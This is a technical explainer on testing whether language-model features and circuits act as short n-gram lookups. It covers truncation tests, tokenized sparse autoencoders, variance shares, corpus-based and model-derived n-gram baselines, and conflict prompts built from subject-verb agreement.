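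## Measuring how much of an activation the last few tokens fix

To test whether a feature depends on distant context, a researcher can run the model twice, once on the full text and once on only its last n tokens, and compare the feature's activation at the final position. If the two activations match, the last n tokens were enough to produce the full-text activation.

### Cutting off the earlier text

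Dooms and Wilhelm first applied this test to the whole residual stream. They shortened the input to a beginning-of-sequence marker followed by the last n tokens. They kept the marker because attention heads tend to rely on it, and models behave strangely without it. They then measured the cosine similarity between the full-context and short-context vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

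In GPT-2 small, the similarity increases with n, and three tokens generally give a good approximation at every layer. A single token already gives a high similarity in every model tested, including Gemma 2B. A second test used about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens to find the single token whose short-context vector was closest to each prompt's final vector. At every layer of every model, the closest token was the prompt's own last token, or a variant with different spacing or capitals, more than 20 per cent of the time. Gemma 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a random guess would almost never be right.

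The high similarities are weaker evidence than they look because a component shared by every vector in the layer can produce them. Suppose each vector is the sum of the same component of length 9 and a perpendicular component of length 3 that depends on the text (these figures are invented). Two vectors whose text-dependent components are perpendicular to each other still have a cosine similarity of 81 / 90 = 0.9, although they share only what every vector has. The nearest-token result avoids most of this problem because a shared component raises the similarity to every candidate.

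In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a network to split each activation of Gemma-2-2B into a part predictable from earlier positions and a novel part. On web text, the predictable part supplied about 80 per cent of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17 per cent of the variance, while the novel part supplied about 20 per cent of the length and explained 66 per cent of the variance.

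A good approximation of the vector also may not preserve the model's predictions. In a post about the method, Dooms and Wilhelm say that the short-context vectors don't achieve a similar loss or accuracy. The part of the activation that the last three tokens miss may be small, but the model's predictions are worse without it.

### The shortest suffix that restores a feature

Dooms and Wilhelm measure how many tokens it takes to activate a single feature. They take the prompt on which the feature is most active and give the model only the last n tokens, increasing n step by step. They record the smallest n at which the feature has any positive activation and the smallest n at which it reaches 90 per cent of its maximum.

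Suppose a feature peaks at 20 on the word "Court" in a sentence about the United States Supreme Court. Its activation is 4 given "Court" alone, 15 given "Supreme Court", and 19 given "States Supreme Court". The feature is positive with just one token, but its minimum suffix length at the 90 per cent threshold is 3, because it takes three tokens for the activation to reach 18. A bigram lookup therefore couldn't rely on this feature at full strength, but a 4-gram lookup could.

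Dooms and Wilhelm ran the procedure on layers 5 and 10 of GPT-2 small, using only features whose highest activation exceeded 10. Short suffixes gave every layer 5 feature a positive activation, while some layer 10 features needed longer ones. This fits their observation that single tokens activate most features in early layers and that two-token phrases become more important later, once attention has combined neighbouring tokens.

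The minimum suffix length can understate how much a feature depends on context, because it comes from one prompt where the context was favourable. Suppose a "bank" feature reaches 20 in an article about finance, 19 on "bank" alone and 2 after "river". Its minimum suffix length is 1, yet one earlier word nearly switches it off. To catch such cases, a researcher has to sample ordinary occurrences of "bank" as well as the strongest one. Shortening a prompt also moves the final token close to the start of the text, so a feature that is sensitive to position may look more or less dependent on context than it is. Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge this and add that a feature may depend on a combination of causes, such as a particular last token and an earlier repetition of it.

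A researcher can also start with single tokens and look for the features they activate. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a version of this search for the GemmaScope dictionaries. The search places each of 255,994 candidate tokens in a short template and records how strongly the target feature responds. For one feature, this takes 87.4 per cent fewer token positions than scanning a text corpus. The search can show that a token is enough to activate a feature, but it will miss a feature that needs a paragraph of context.

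The model's output also has a minimum suffix length. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines the minimal context length of a prediction as the length of the shortest suffix from which the model still predicts the correct next token, with a probability at least 0.2 above that of the runner-up. The definition applies only where the model was already correct and confident given the full text, so it leaves out the uncertain predictions where context may matter most. Within one circuit, a feature's minimum suffix length can differ from the output's. A feature for the topic of an article may need hundreds of tokens, while the last two tokens are enough for the prediction. The circuit's output would then pass the test for a trigram lookup even though one of its nodes would fail.

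### How many features follow common n-grams

Dooms and Wilhelm also looked at how common such features are in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They estimated that 35 to 45 per cent of the features reconstruct common unigrams and almost 70 per cent reconstruct common bigrams. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some features must do both.

They looked most closely at layer 8, where single tokens activated 76 per cent of the features. They then checked whether a feature's response to isolated tokens predicted which tokens would activate it in longer prompts. The strongest isolated token matched for 39 per cent of these features, and at least one token matched for 66 per cent, or about 30 and 50 per cent of the whole dictionary. The other features that single tokens activated respond to some token in isolation, but that response poorly predicts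 what they do in real text. On this evidence, about half of the dictionary looks token-like, rather than 76 per cent.

The size of the non-local remainder is less clear. The paper gives 24 per cent as the share of layer-8 features that no single token activates, while the post gives about 24 per cent as the share that no short n-gram activates. The latter share should be smaller if any feature needs a two-token phrase, so 24 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the non-local remainder. According to the paper, a minority of features respond to none of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens, and these features are more interesting semantically.

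The two researchers also labelled the first 21 features of the layer-8 dictionary by hand. Thirteen responded to a single token, such as "Pier", or to a collection of tokens, such as the words for weeks, months and years. Three responded to collections of bigrams, such as a number followed by "s", as in "20s". Most of the rest appeared to involve attention to earlier text.

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the large number of these features in a dictionary to imbalanced training data. Every position in the training text counts towards an SAE's error, so a pattern that occurs a million times has far more influence than one that occurs once. In OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, they counted about 2,000 n-grams that could be more than a million times as frequent as a rare one. If the SAE devotes its capacity to frequent patterns, it should reconstruct common tokens more accurately, and it does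 so in layers 5, 8 and 11. Fewer features also activate on the more common n-grams. The effect on accuracy is weaker for bigrams, perhaps because common bigrams consist of common tokens that the SAE already reconstructs well.

This explanation depends on the truncation results. In a training text of 256 tokens, the length they used for their own SAEs, only one position has exactly one token of context, and every later position has more. Single-token patterns can therefore dominate training only if vectors with long contexts still resemble those with short ones. The evidence also fits a different explanation, in which many directions in the model itself represent token identity and the SAE recovers them correctly. Training an SAE on a sample with more even n-gram frequencies would help distinguish the two explanations.

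### A stored vector for each token

If the last token fixes a large part of each activation, an SAE could store that part in a table and save its features for the rest. Dooms and Wilhelm built this and called it a tokenized SAE. Its reconstruction of an activation x at a position with token t is

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_lookup(t), where f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc).

The first two terms are the ordinary SAE. The last term is a row from a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Whenever the current token is "York", the decoder adds the same vector, regardless of the preceding text. The encoder doesn't use the table, so it computes feature activations as in an ordinary SAE.

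They initialised each row with the vector the model produces when given only the beginning marker and the row's token, scaled by a factor α. They scaled the initial encoder weights by 1 − α so that the table and the features wouldn't both reconstruct the whole activation. Setting α to 0.5 worked well in all their experiments. They then trained the rows with a learning rate up to 100 times that of the features, because each row is updated only when its token occurs.

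On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25 per cent fewer active features. In training on layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. The table also seems to have replaced the token features, since fewer than 5 per cent of the features in the layer 8 tokenized SAEs activated strongly on any single token.

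To test whether the benefit holds in a larger model, they trained top-k SAEs, which keep only the k most active features at each position, on three layers of Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's loss rose, as a fraction of its original loss.

| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Added loss, ordinary SAE | Added loss, tokenized SAE | Reduction |
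|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The table helps at all three layers, but proportionally less in the deeper ones. That would fit with the last token fixing less of the activation as the model adds context, but three layers are too few to establish a trend. These SAEs also trained on only 70 million tokens, compared with about 300 million for the main GPT-2 experiments, so further training could change the gaps.

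There is only weak evidence that the remaining features are more interesting. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each of five SAEs by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from. On a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics, adding the table raised the average complexity from 1.7 to 3.0 for top-k SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for the standard design. But RES-JB, which has no table, scored 2.5, so SAEs without a table differed from one another by about as much as the table seemed to contribute. In the main comparison of designs, the table in the standard version also never trained, by mistake, which probably makes the method look worse than it is.

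A table with 50,257 rows adds a lot of capacity to a dictionary of 12,288 features, and a reader of the post asked whether the extra capacity alone explained the gains. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that 6,144 features plus a table had lower reconstruction error than 49,152 ordinary features, a fairly close match in total size. But both SAEs had trained on only 130 million tokens, and the larger SAE was still improving slightly faster. Dooms and Wilhelm hadn't run the full-length comparison. In their tokenized SAEs for layers 5 to 10, between 10 and 50 per cent of features were also dead, meaning they never activated usefully.

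The table is useful for circuit analysis as well as reconstruction, because each row's contribution is a node whose input needs no interpretation. If the edge to an output comes from the "York" row, that edge depends only on the current token. Labelling the node with its token may still be too specific, since a row typically has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with its nearest neighbour. A later feature that reads from the row for "9" could be reading a direction that many numbers share.

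The learned rows are also good at identifying the last token. In prompts of 128 tokens, the row most similar to the final activation was the right one in 88 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. The token's identity is therefore still readable after a long context, but a model could preserve it in a few directions while context determined everything else. The scale of the learned rows doesn't measure the token's share either, because it depends partly on where training starts. A run that started with α at 0 ended near 0.3, while one that started at 0.3 rose towards 0.5 and had a lower loss. The scale settled at around 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and 0.4 in the later layers of Pythia-1.4B, but this difference may not mean that tokens fix less in the larger model.

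A contextual feature may depend on the current token as much as on the earlier ones, so separating the token from the context can also remove information the feature uses. In earlier versions, Dooms and Wilhelm removed the single-token directions from the encoder's input as well. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context. Without the token directions, features like this tended not to fire on those words.

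### Fast features aren't always token features

Later designs separate features by how quickly they change from one token to the next. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves 20 per cent of a dictionary for high-level features. An extra training term encourages these features to have similar activations on adjacent tokens and different ones on unrelated texts. The other 80 per cent of the dictionary reconstructs what the high-level features leave out. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-level features scored 0.10 and the others 0.15 on a measure of abrupt change, where lower means smoother. In a dictionary with the same split but without the extra term, the high-level features scored 0.15 and the others 0.12. The temporal version explained 75 per cent of the variance in the activations, about the same as its competitors, so separating the features did little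 harm to reconstruction.

The 20 to 80 split is a design choice, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the model is contextual. The training term also affects what the high-level group contains. In Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour. Simple classifiers that read five features then became 11 percentage points better at identifying which text a token came from, and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech.

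Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid a fixed split by learning a timescale for each feature. Each feature has a state h that combines its previous state with its new activation a:

h(t) = λ h(t−1) + (1 − λ) a(t).

With λ = 0, the state depends only on the new activation. With λ = 0.9, about half of an old activation remains after seven tokens. Training favours a high λ if carrying the feature forward helps to reconstruct later activations. In both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, most features were fast and a small fraction were slow. Luo and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify the subject of the text from the slowest features.

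Slow features are good candidates for contextual computation, but fast features can depend on context too, because the new activation a(t) comes from a residual stream that already includes information from earlier tokens. For example, a feature that fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers would switch on and off within one token. Fast features therefore still need the truncation test, and this result doesn't establish that most features are token features.

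Wang and colleagues instead trained SAEs on the average activation over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of features, 34.8 per cent passed their test for high-level meaning, compared with 17.2 per cent for the token-level SAE on the same model. The chunk features have no activation at a particular token, so they are hard to use as nodes in a circuit that predicts the next token.

### The share of variance

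Truncation measures what the model does when the earlier text is missing. A complementary measure is how much a feature's activation varies in real text once the last n tokens are known. The standard decomposition of variance gives

share fixed by the last n tokens = Var(E[a | last n tokens]) / Var(a).

Here a is the activation, and E[a | last n tokens] is its average over every place where those n tokens occur. The share is 1 if the last n tokens completely determine the activation, and 0 if the average is the same whatever those tokens are.

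Suppose half of the positions in a small corpus hold the token "York". A feature has an activation of 8 when "New" comes before "York" and 4 when another word does, and the two cases are equally common. At all other positions the activation is 0. The overall mean is then

¼ × 8 + ¼ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 3,

and the variance is

¼ × 64 + ¼ × 16 − 3² = 11.

Given only the last token, the expected activation is 6 for "York" and 0 for anything else. The variance of these expected values is ½ × 36 − 3² = 9. The last token therefore explains 9/11 of the variance, or 82 per cent. The last two tokens distinguish "New York" from the other cases, so they explain all of it.

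The last token's share is 82 per cent, high enough to suggest a bigram lookup, even though the word before "York" can double the activation. This is because most of the variance is between "York" and everything else. If "York" filled only one position in a thousand, the share would be 90 per cent. If the researcher looked only at positions with "York", it would be 0, because the last token would be the same everywhere and "New" would account for all the variation. The figure for those positions is the relevant one when a circuit explains prompts that end in "York". A sensible report would give both the overall share and the variance that remains within each token.

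The example also shows why truncation and averaging can give different answers. With "York" alone as input, the feature might have an activation of 4, as it does when "New" is missing, but its average over real occurrences is 6. Dooms and Wilhelm had a similar choice when they initialised their table. They used the activation of each token in isolation because they expected it to be less noisy than the average over a corpus, but they didn't compare the two experimentally.

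The last few tokens and the earlier context carry overlapping information, so even when the last few tokens explain most of an activation, the earlier context can explain much of it too. In an article about New York, for example, the earlier paragraphs already make "York" likely. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at the preceding 500 positions could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. This is consistent with the similarity between long-context and single-token vectors. Their method finds the combination of earlier activations that best fits the current one after seeing it, which is easier than predicting it in advance.

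The share becomes hard to estimate as n grows, because most long n-grams occur only once in a sample. The average activation for a unique n-gram is its single observed value, so the n-gram appears to predict that value perfectly. Suppose a feature's activations are pure noise, unrelated to any token. If every n-gram in the sample occurs twice, the formula gives a share of about 0.5, and if every n-gram occurs once, it gives exactly 1. The estimated share would therefore rise to 1 as n grows for any feature, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that every feature in a circuit is an n-gram lookup.

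The remedy is to compute the averages on one set of documents and test them on another. If â is the average activation that the first set gives for an n-gram, and ā is the overall mean, the share on the second set is

1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)².

For an n-gram that never occurs in the first set, the researcher can use the average for its last n−1 tokens, or fewer if necessary. Each document has to go entirely into one set, because phrases often repeat within a document. This estimate tends to be too low, and can be negative, because the averages for rare n-grams are noisy. Using the same sample to compute the averages and measure the share gives an estimate that is too high, so the true share usually lies between the two.

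A shuffled control helps show how much of an apparent effect comes from the fitting itself. Luo and colleagues used one when they tested whether a feature's past activations help reconstruct later ones. On held-out text, past activations from the same document recovered part of the SAE's error, but activations from shuffled documents recovered none. The equivalent for the variance share is to shuffle the activations across positions and recalculate the share. If the last four tokens explain 95 per cent of the variance in the real activations and 90 per cent in the shuffled ones, most of the apparent fit comes from n-grams that occur too few times to give a reliable average.

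## Building an n-gram baseline for the circuit's predictions

Measuring single features does not show how the whole circuit's prediction depends on context. A feature that needs several paragraphs of context can belong to a circuit whose output barely changes when those paragraphs change, and token features can combine into a prediction that uses the whole prompt. To test the circuit's prediction, a researcher builds an n-gram baseline, which uses only the last n−1 tokens, and compares its next-token distribution with the circuit's on the same prompts.

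The researcher first needs a next-token distribution from the circuit, because an attribution graph includes only the most likely next tokens. One way to get it is to keep the circuit's features at their values on the prompt, set everything outside the circuit to its average over ordinary text, and apply softmax to the resulting logits. The averages are the same for every prompt, so context can affect the output only through the circuit. Running the intact model on the same prompts also helps. If the model's predictions differ from the n-gram baseline but the circuit's don't, the circuit omits part of the model's computation, and it would be a mistake to call the model's prediction a lookup.

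### Counting in a corpus

The simplest baseline is a ratio of counts. For a context c of n−1 tokens and a candidate next token b,

P(b | c) = count(c followed by b) / count(c).

The best corpus is the one the model trained on. Researchers can search the training data of the Pythia models, which trained on a public collection called the Pile, and of the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Heineman (2026) lists all the data among the institute's Olmo releases. The training data of models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't public, so outsiders need a proxy. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) suggests open collections such as Dolma, DCLM and FineWeb.

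Some evidence suggests that counts from a proxy corpus are good enough for broad comparisons. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They predicted each model's log-probability for a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. The fit hardly changed when they replaced counts from the model's training corpus with counts from another corpus.

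But that fit covers about 78,000 words, and errors in individual counts can average out over so many. A circuit study may use only 20 prompts, so a single phrase that was unusually common in the training data could affect the result. A researcher who has to use a proxy can count in two corpora and drop any prompt whose most likely continuation differs between them.

A more practical problem is that an existing n-gram index may use a different tokenizer from the model. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts n-grams of any length in trillions of tokens. Its public service covers the Pile and the training data of several Olmo 2 models, according to the *API Endpoint* documentation, but splits both with Llama 2's tokenizer. Pythia splits text differently, so two adjacent tokens in the index may be one token or three for Pythia. Michaelov and colleagues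 avoided the problem by counting whole words and testing only words that were single tokens in every model. Exact token counts require an index built with the model's own tokenizer.

### Long contexts and missing counts

A bigram baseline needs little data because most tokens occur many times. For larger n, the number of different contexts grows quickly, and a full table becomes impractical. Liu and colleagues estimate that a 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. They instead use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, so finding the first and last is enough to count them. Counting a phrase in that corpus takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

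Even a huge corpus doesn't contain every context. If c never occurs, the formula above divides zero by zero. The usual remedy is back-off, which drops the earliest token of the context and tries again. Some versions also shorten the context whenever a particular candidate has a count of zero. The candidates' probabilities then come from different contexts and need rescaling to add up to 1. Liu and colleagues shorten the context only when the context itself is missing, so all candidates share one context and the comparison with a circuit is cleaner. A continuation that never followed that context still has a probability of zero.

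Smoothing removes the zeros by mixing in the estimate from a shorter context. A simple version is

P(b | c) = [count(c followed by b) + k P(b | c′)] / [count(c) + k],

where c′ is c without its first token and k sets the weight of the shorter context. Suppose c occurs four times, always before "are", while c′ gives "are" a probability of 0.7 and "is" 0.3. With k = 4, the smoothed probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15. If c had occurred 4,000 times, the shorter context would have had almost no effect.

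Liu and colleagues also tested a predictor with no fixed n, the ∞-gram, which uses the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus. On held-out text from the Pile, it gave the correct next token a probability above 0.5 in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. The median match was six tokens long. When at least 15 tokens matched, the ∞-gram was right more than 75 per cent of the time. Before testing, they removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test text so that the ∞-gram could not copy the answer from them.

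The ∞-gram is a poor baseline for a claim about a short lookup because its window changes with the prompt. For a famous sentence, it may match every word, so a circuit that agrees with it could be using every word too. The ∞-gram is better for detecting memorised text. If a long stretch of a prompt occurs word for word in the training data, the model may have memorised the right answer, even if the circuit appears to use context.

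*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended exact search to 46 terabytes of text with a compressed index 44 per cent the size of the text. The earlier engine's indexes are several times larger than their corpora. The compressed version is slower, and it searches raw characters instead of tokens, so a search for "cabinet is" also counts "cabinet issued". According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, the public service includes web crawls up to July 2025 but has no query that returns a next-token distribution, so a researcher has to count each candidate separately.

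The original service returns distributions, but it estimates them from at most 1,000 occurrences of the context. A token with a true probability of 0.001 will be missing from about 37 per cent of samples of 1,000. For the tokens that a circuit promotes, the separate query for a single continuation is safer, because it divides the full count of the context followed by that token by the full count of the context.

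For long windows, a researcher can also train a network that sees only the last n−1 tokens, which can handle contexts that no corpus contains. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) compares many ways to estimate n-gram probabilities, from smoothed counts to transformers, for n up to 32. The language models in the comparison converge to the same loss, which suggests that they predict about as well as possible from those windows. If a circuit's predictions match those of such a network, that supports the claim that the circuit uses only local input. It isn't evidence that the circuit stores a table, since the network may compute its predictions in some other way.

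### Measuring the match

The simplest metric is top-1 agreement, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the baseline have the same most likely token. It is easy to understand but coarse. It counts (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) as disagreeing, though they are nearly identical, and counts (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) as agreeing.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the whole distribution. With p for the circuit's probabilities and q for the baseline's,

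KL(p || q) = Σ p(b) log [p(b) / q(b)], summed over all next tokens b.

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is infinite if the baseline gives zero probability to any token that has nonzero probability under the circuit. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the divergence is infinite for almost any baseline made from raw counts. Nguyen avoids infinite values by using the variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities and always lies between 0 and 1.

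Chang and Bergen's correlation of surprisals, described earlier, is convenient for large samples but misses some differences because it uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. It is also unaffected by scale. If every surprisal from a circuit were twice the baseline's, the correlation would be 1, even though a token with a baseline probability of 0.5 would have a probability of 0.25 in the circuit.

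A high correlation can also come from word frequency alone. Except at the very start of training, the three simple measures that Michaelov and colleagues used explained at least half of the variance in a model's log-probabilities, even for their largest models. These models clearly use context, so a correlation of 0.7 with n-gram probabilities is weak evidence of a lookup. A useful control is a unigram baseline, which gives every word its overall frequency regardless of what came before. If a circuit matches the bigram baseline hardly better than the unigram one, the match is weak evidence that the circuit uses the last token.

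### Choosing the best rule for every prediction

The best-known comparison between transformers and n-gram statistics is Nguyen's. His rules keep, skip or leave open each of up to seven tokens before the prediction. In one story, the model's top prediction after "Roxy loved to" was "play". The rule that came closest to the model's prediction, which used a full stop, then any token, then "loved to", also predicted "play".

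Nguyen evaluated a 160-million-parameter model on about 22,000 tokens of held-out TinyStories text and a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 tokens of Wikipedia. He got the 79 and 68 per cent agreement mentioned earlier by using his largest set of rules and picking the closest rule for each prediction. He also reported results for smaller sets of rules and for a single fixed back-off rule.

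| Predictor, with up to seven tokens of context | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed back-off rule | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best number of final tokens, chosen for each prediction | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops each token | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best rule of any kind | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The first two rows both use an unbroken run of tokens at the end of the prompt as context. In the first row, the back-off rule uses the longest run that occurs in the training data, while the second row uses whichever run best fits the model's output. This change alone adds almost nine percentage points on each dataset.

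The choice of rule depends on the model's output, so two prompts that end in the same seven tokens can get different rules because of text a paragraph earlier. Agreement with the chosen rule is therefore weaker evidence of a lookup than agreement with one fixed rule. In an extreme example from Nguyen, each token in the vocabulary has a rule that always predicts it, so the best rule would agree with any model 100 per cent of the time.

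To guard against such trivial success, he also measured the distance between the rules' full distributions and the model's. With the best rule of any kind, the average variational distance was 0.274 on TinyStories and 0.388 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.466 and 0.600 for fixed back-off. The larger sets of rules therefore describe the model's distributions better, but 0.388 is still large for a rule picked from hundreds with the model's output already known.

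The fixed back-off rule is the fairer reference for a lookup, but it matches the model's predictions rather poorly. On Wikipedia, its agreement with the model's top prediction reached 43.9 per cent with four tokens of context, whereas the word that actually came next matched that prediction 54.9 per cent of the time. Agreement was the same with seven tokens, perhaps because the longest matching context is often too rare to give good estimates.

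A baseline that uses different rules for different prompts could still be fair if the method for choosing the rule used only the last n−1 tokens and the researcher fitted that method on other text. The rules and the method together would then be an n-gram predictor.

### Baselines taken from the model

A circuit can fail to match corpus counts for reasons unrelated to context. The proxy corpus may not represent the training data well, or the model may never have learned the statistics of a rare token. A model-derived baseline avoids these problems because it uses the model's own output to estimate what the model predicts given only the last token.

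One such baseline is an average. The researcher runs the model on ordinary text, collects its next-token distributions at every position where the last token is a, and averages the probabilities. Suppose the model's predictions are perfect, so that in each longer context h that ends in a, it gives b the true probability P(b | h). The average is then

Σ P(h | a) P(b | h) = P(b | a), summed over all contexts h that end in a,

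which is exactly the bigram probability. A perfect model that uses every word of its context therefore has the same averages as a bigram table. If a model's averages match the corpus, this shows that the model has learned the right overall frequencies, but not whether it uses context. To learn about context, a researcher has to compare the circuit's output on each prompt with the average for that prompt's last token.

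The other model-derived baseline is the model's output when it receives only the last token, usually after a beginning-of-text marker. This takes one run per token, but the token's position at the start of the text can also affect the output. For example, "York" mostly follows "New" in ordinary text, but a text that opens with "York" may well be about the English city.

Training also includes few single-token contexts. Nguyen trained one transformer normally and another in which each token could attend only to itself, then gave both every token in TinyStories in isolation. The restricted model's outputs were much closer to the bigram probabilities. Both models did worse on rare tokens. In a separate experiment, he trained a larger model until it overfitted, and its loss on short contexts eventually rose even though its loss on the full training contexts kept falling. A model's output on a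 single token can therefore be a poor guide to what it does with that token in running text.

The two kinds of baseline are most informative when a circuit matches only one of them. Suppose a circuit gives the same distribution on every prompt that ends in "York", and this distribution equals the model's average for "York" but not the corpus frequencies. The circuit then behaves as a bigram lookup whose table differs from the corpus frequencies. The difference could come from further training as a chat assistant or from a poorly chosen proxy corpus.

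If the circuit instead matches the corpus but not the model's average, it's still a lookup, but it omits something the model usually does after "York". This could be a correction that the model learned later and that runs through other features. A match with the single-token output but not the average also suggests a lookup. In that case, ordinary contexts tend to shift the model's prediction in a consistent direction, and the circuit doesn't include that shift.

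Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks, described earlier, provide a baseline inside the model. Their mask gives every weight in the layers a multiplier between 0 and 1, and they train the multipliers to minimise

cross-entropy with the bigram distribution + λ × (average multiplier).

The second term favours masks that remove more weights, and λ sets how strongly. During training, the method gradually pushes the multipliers towards 0 or 1, so each weight ends up either in the subnetwork or out of it. The correlation with bigram surprisals levelled off at about 10 million active parameters regardless of model size. The sparse Pythia 1B subnetwork mentioned earlier, with a correlation of 0.959, has only about 1.4 million active parameters.

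They suggest using the subnetwork as a starting point. A researcher would add a proposed circuit's parameters to it and measure how the predictions move away from the bigram distribution. If the circuit uses context, the change should depend on the earlier tokens. This method has to be adapted for an attribution graph, whose nodes are features rather than weights. Removing the subnetwork to see what remains doesn't work, because the model then just repeats one common token.

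The search may build a predictor that the intact model never uses. With no penalty on size, Chang and Bergen's best subnetwork of the trained Pythia 1B reached a correlation of 0.987. When they randomised everything except the embedding and unembedding matrices, they still found a subnetwork that reached 0.986. Keeping only those matrices, which leaves little more than the direct path, gave 0.628.

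Reading bigram predictions out of a model's activations is also too easy. In Pythia 1B, a linear map fitted from the input embeddings to the output gave a correlation of 0.936, before any layer had run. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) adds an intervention to this kind of readout. It runs Qwen3-1.7B on artificial sequences from hidden Markov models, in which each symbol depends on a hidden state, and fits linear probes that decode bigram and trigram predictions from the residual stream. It then changes the part of the activation that a probe reads and measures how often the model's output changes as expected, which is evidence that an output baseline can't provide.

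### Conflict prompts

Even a well-built baseline is useless with the wrong prompts. Suppose that, after a certain token, the bigram baseline gives three candidates the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). In context A, the circuit gives exactly the same distribution, so the KL divergence is 0. In context B, which ends in the same token, the circuit gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The divergence is then

0.1 log(0.1/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.1)
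≈ −0.18 − 0.08 + 1.36 = 1.10 nats.

If all the test prompts resemble A, the circuit passes as a perfect bigram lookup although its prediction depends on context.

A random sample of text may not help much, because if contexts like B make up one in a hundred occurrences of the token, the average divergence is 0.011 nats, which is easy to dismiss as noise in the counts. The test set therefore has to include conflict prompts on purpose, and the researcher should report the results on them separately.

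The average divergence can also be split into two useful parts. Let p̄ be the average of the circuit's distributions over a set of prompts that all end in the same token. For any baseline q,

average KL(p || q) = average KL(p || p̄) + KL(p̄ || q).

With equal numbers of A and B prompts, p̄ is (0.35, 0.25, 0.4), and the average of 0.55 nats splits into 0.23 and 0.32. The 0.23 measures how much the circuit's output varies between prompts with the same last token, which would be zero for any bigram lookup. The 0.32 measures how far the circuit's average output is from the corpus frequencies. A circuit that gave (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) in every context would score 0 on the first part and 0.09 on the second, so it would be a bigram lookup with the wrong frequencies. One couldn't tell this from the total alone.

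To write conflict prompts, a researcher first chooses n, then finds two contexts that share their last n−1 tokens but call for different continuations. Subject–verb agreement works well, as in the earlier cabinet example, and making each of the two nouns either singular or plural gives a balanced set of four prompts.

| Prompt | Bigram baseline should favour | Grammar requires |
|---|---|---|
| The key on the cabinet | is | is |
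| The keys on the cabinet | is | are |
| The key on the cabinets | are | is |
| The keys on the cabinets | are | are |

The second and third prompts are the conflict prompts. The other two, where the baseline and the grammar agree, show whether the circuit works at all. A circuit that always favoured "are" would be right on the second prompt but wrong on the third, so a researcher who used only the second could mistake it for a success.

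These prompts work for n-gram baselines up to n = 4 because, if each word is one token, "key" or "keys" is the fourth token from the end. For a larger n, the researcher has to move the subject further back. "The keys that I left on the cabinet" has six tokens after the subject, so it works up to n = 7.

The second column of the table contains expectations, which the researcher has to check against real counts. For example, "cabinet" often means a group of ministers, which could affect the verb that follows it. The ending should be common enough for a reliable estimate, and the baseline should give the wrong answer a clearly higher probability than the right one.

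A second check is for longer memorised phrases. Liu and colleagues show a prompt for which a 5-gram model predicts the wrong token but a 16-gram match in the corpus gives the right one. A circuit that gets such a prompt right can't be only a 5-gram lookup, but it may still be recalling a longer phrase. To rule this out, a researcher can use unusual combinations of words and confirm that the text from the subject to the end of the prompt doesn't occur in the corpus.

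The intact model also has to get the conflict prompts right. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that large models still predict common n-grams where they shouldn't. If the model predicts "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", a circuit that does the same may accurately describe a real lookup. If the model predicts "are" and the circuit predicts "is", the circuit omits the contextual part of the computation.

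Passing the test shows that the circuit uses information outside the window, but the way it uses that information could be simple. A skip-trigram that links "keys" and "cabinet" to "are" would get the second prompt right without representing the subject of the sentence. More varied prompts, such as "The boxes near the key on the cabinet", make it harder for one simple association to give the right answer every time.

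A circuit can also respond to context without changing its top prediction. Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 0.9 after "The key on the cabinet" and 0.6 after "The keys on the cabinet", with the rest going to "are". Top-1 agreement would count both as matches with the bigram baseline. But the circuit's odds of "is" against "are" fall from 9 to 1.5, while a bigram lookup would give the same odds on both prompts because both end in "cabinet".

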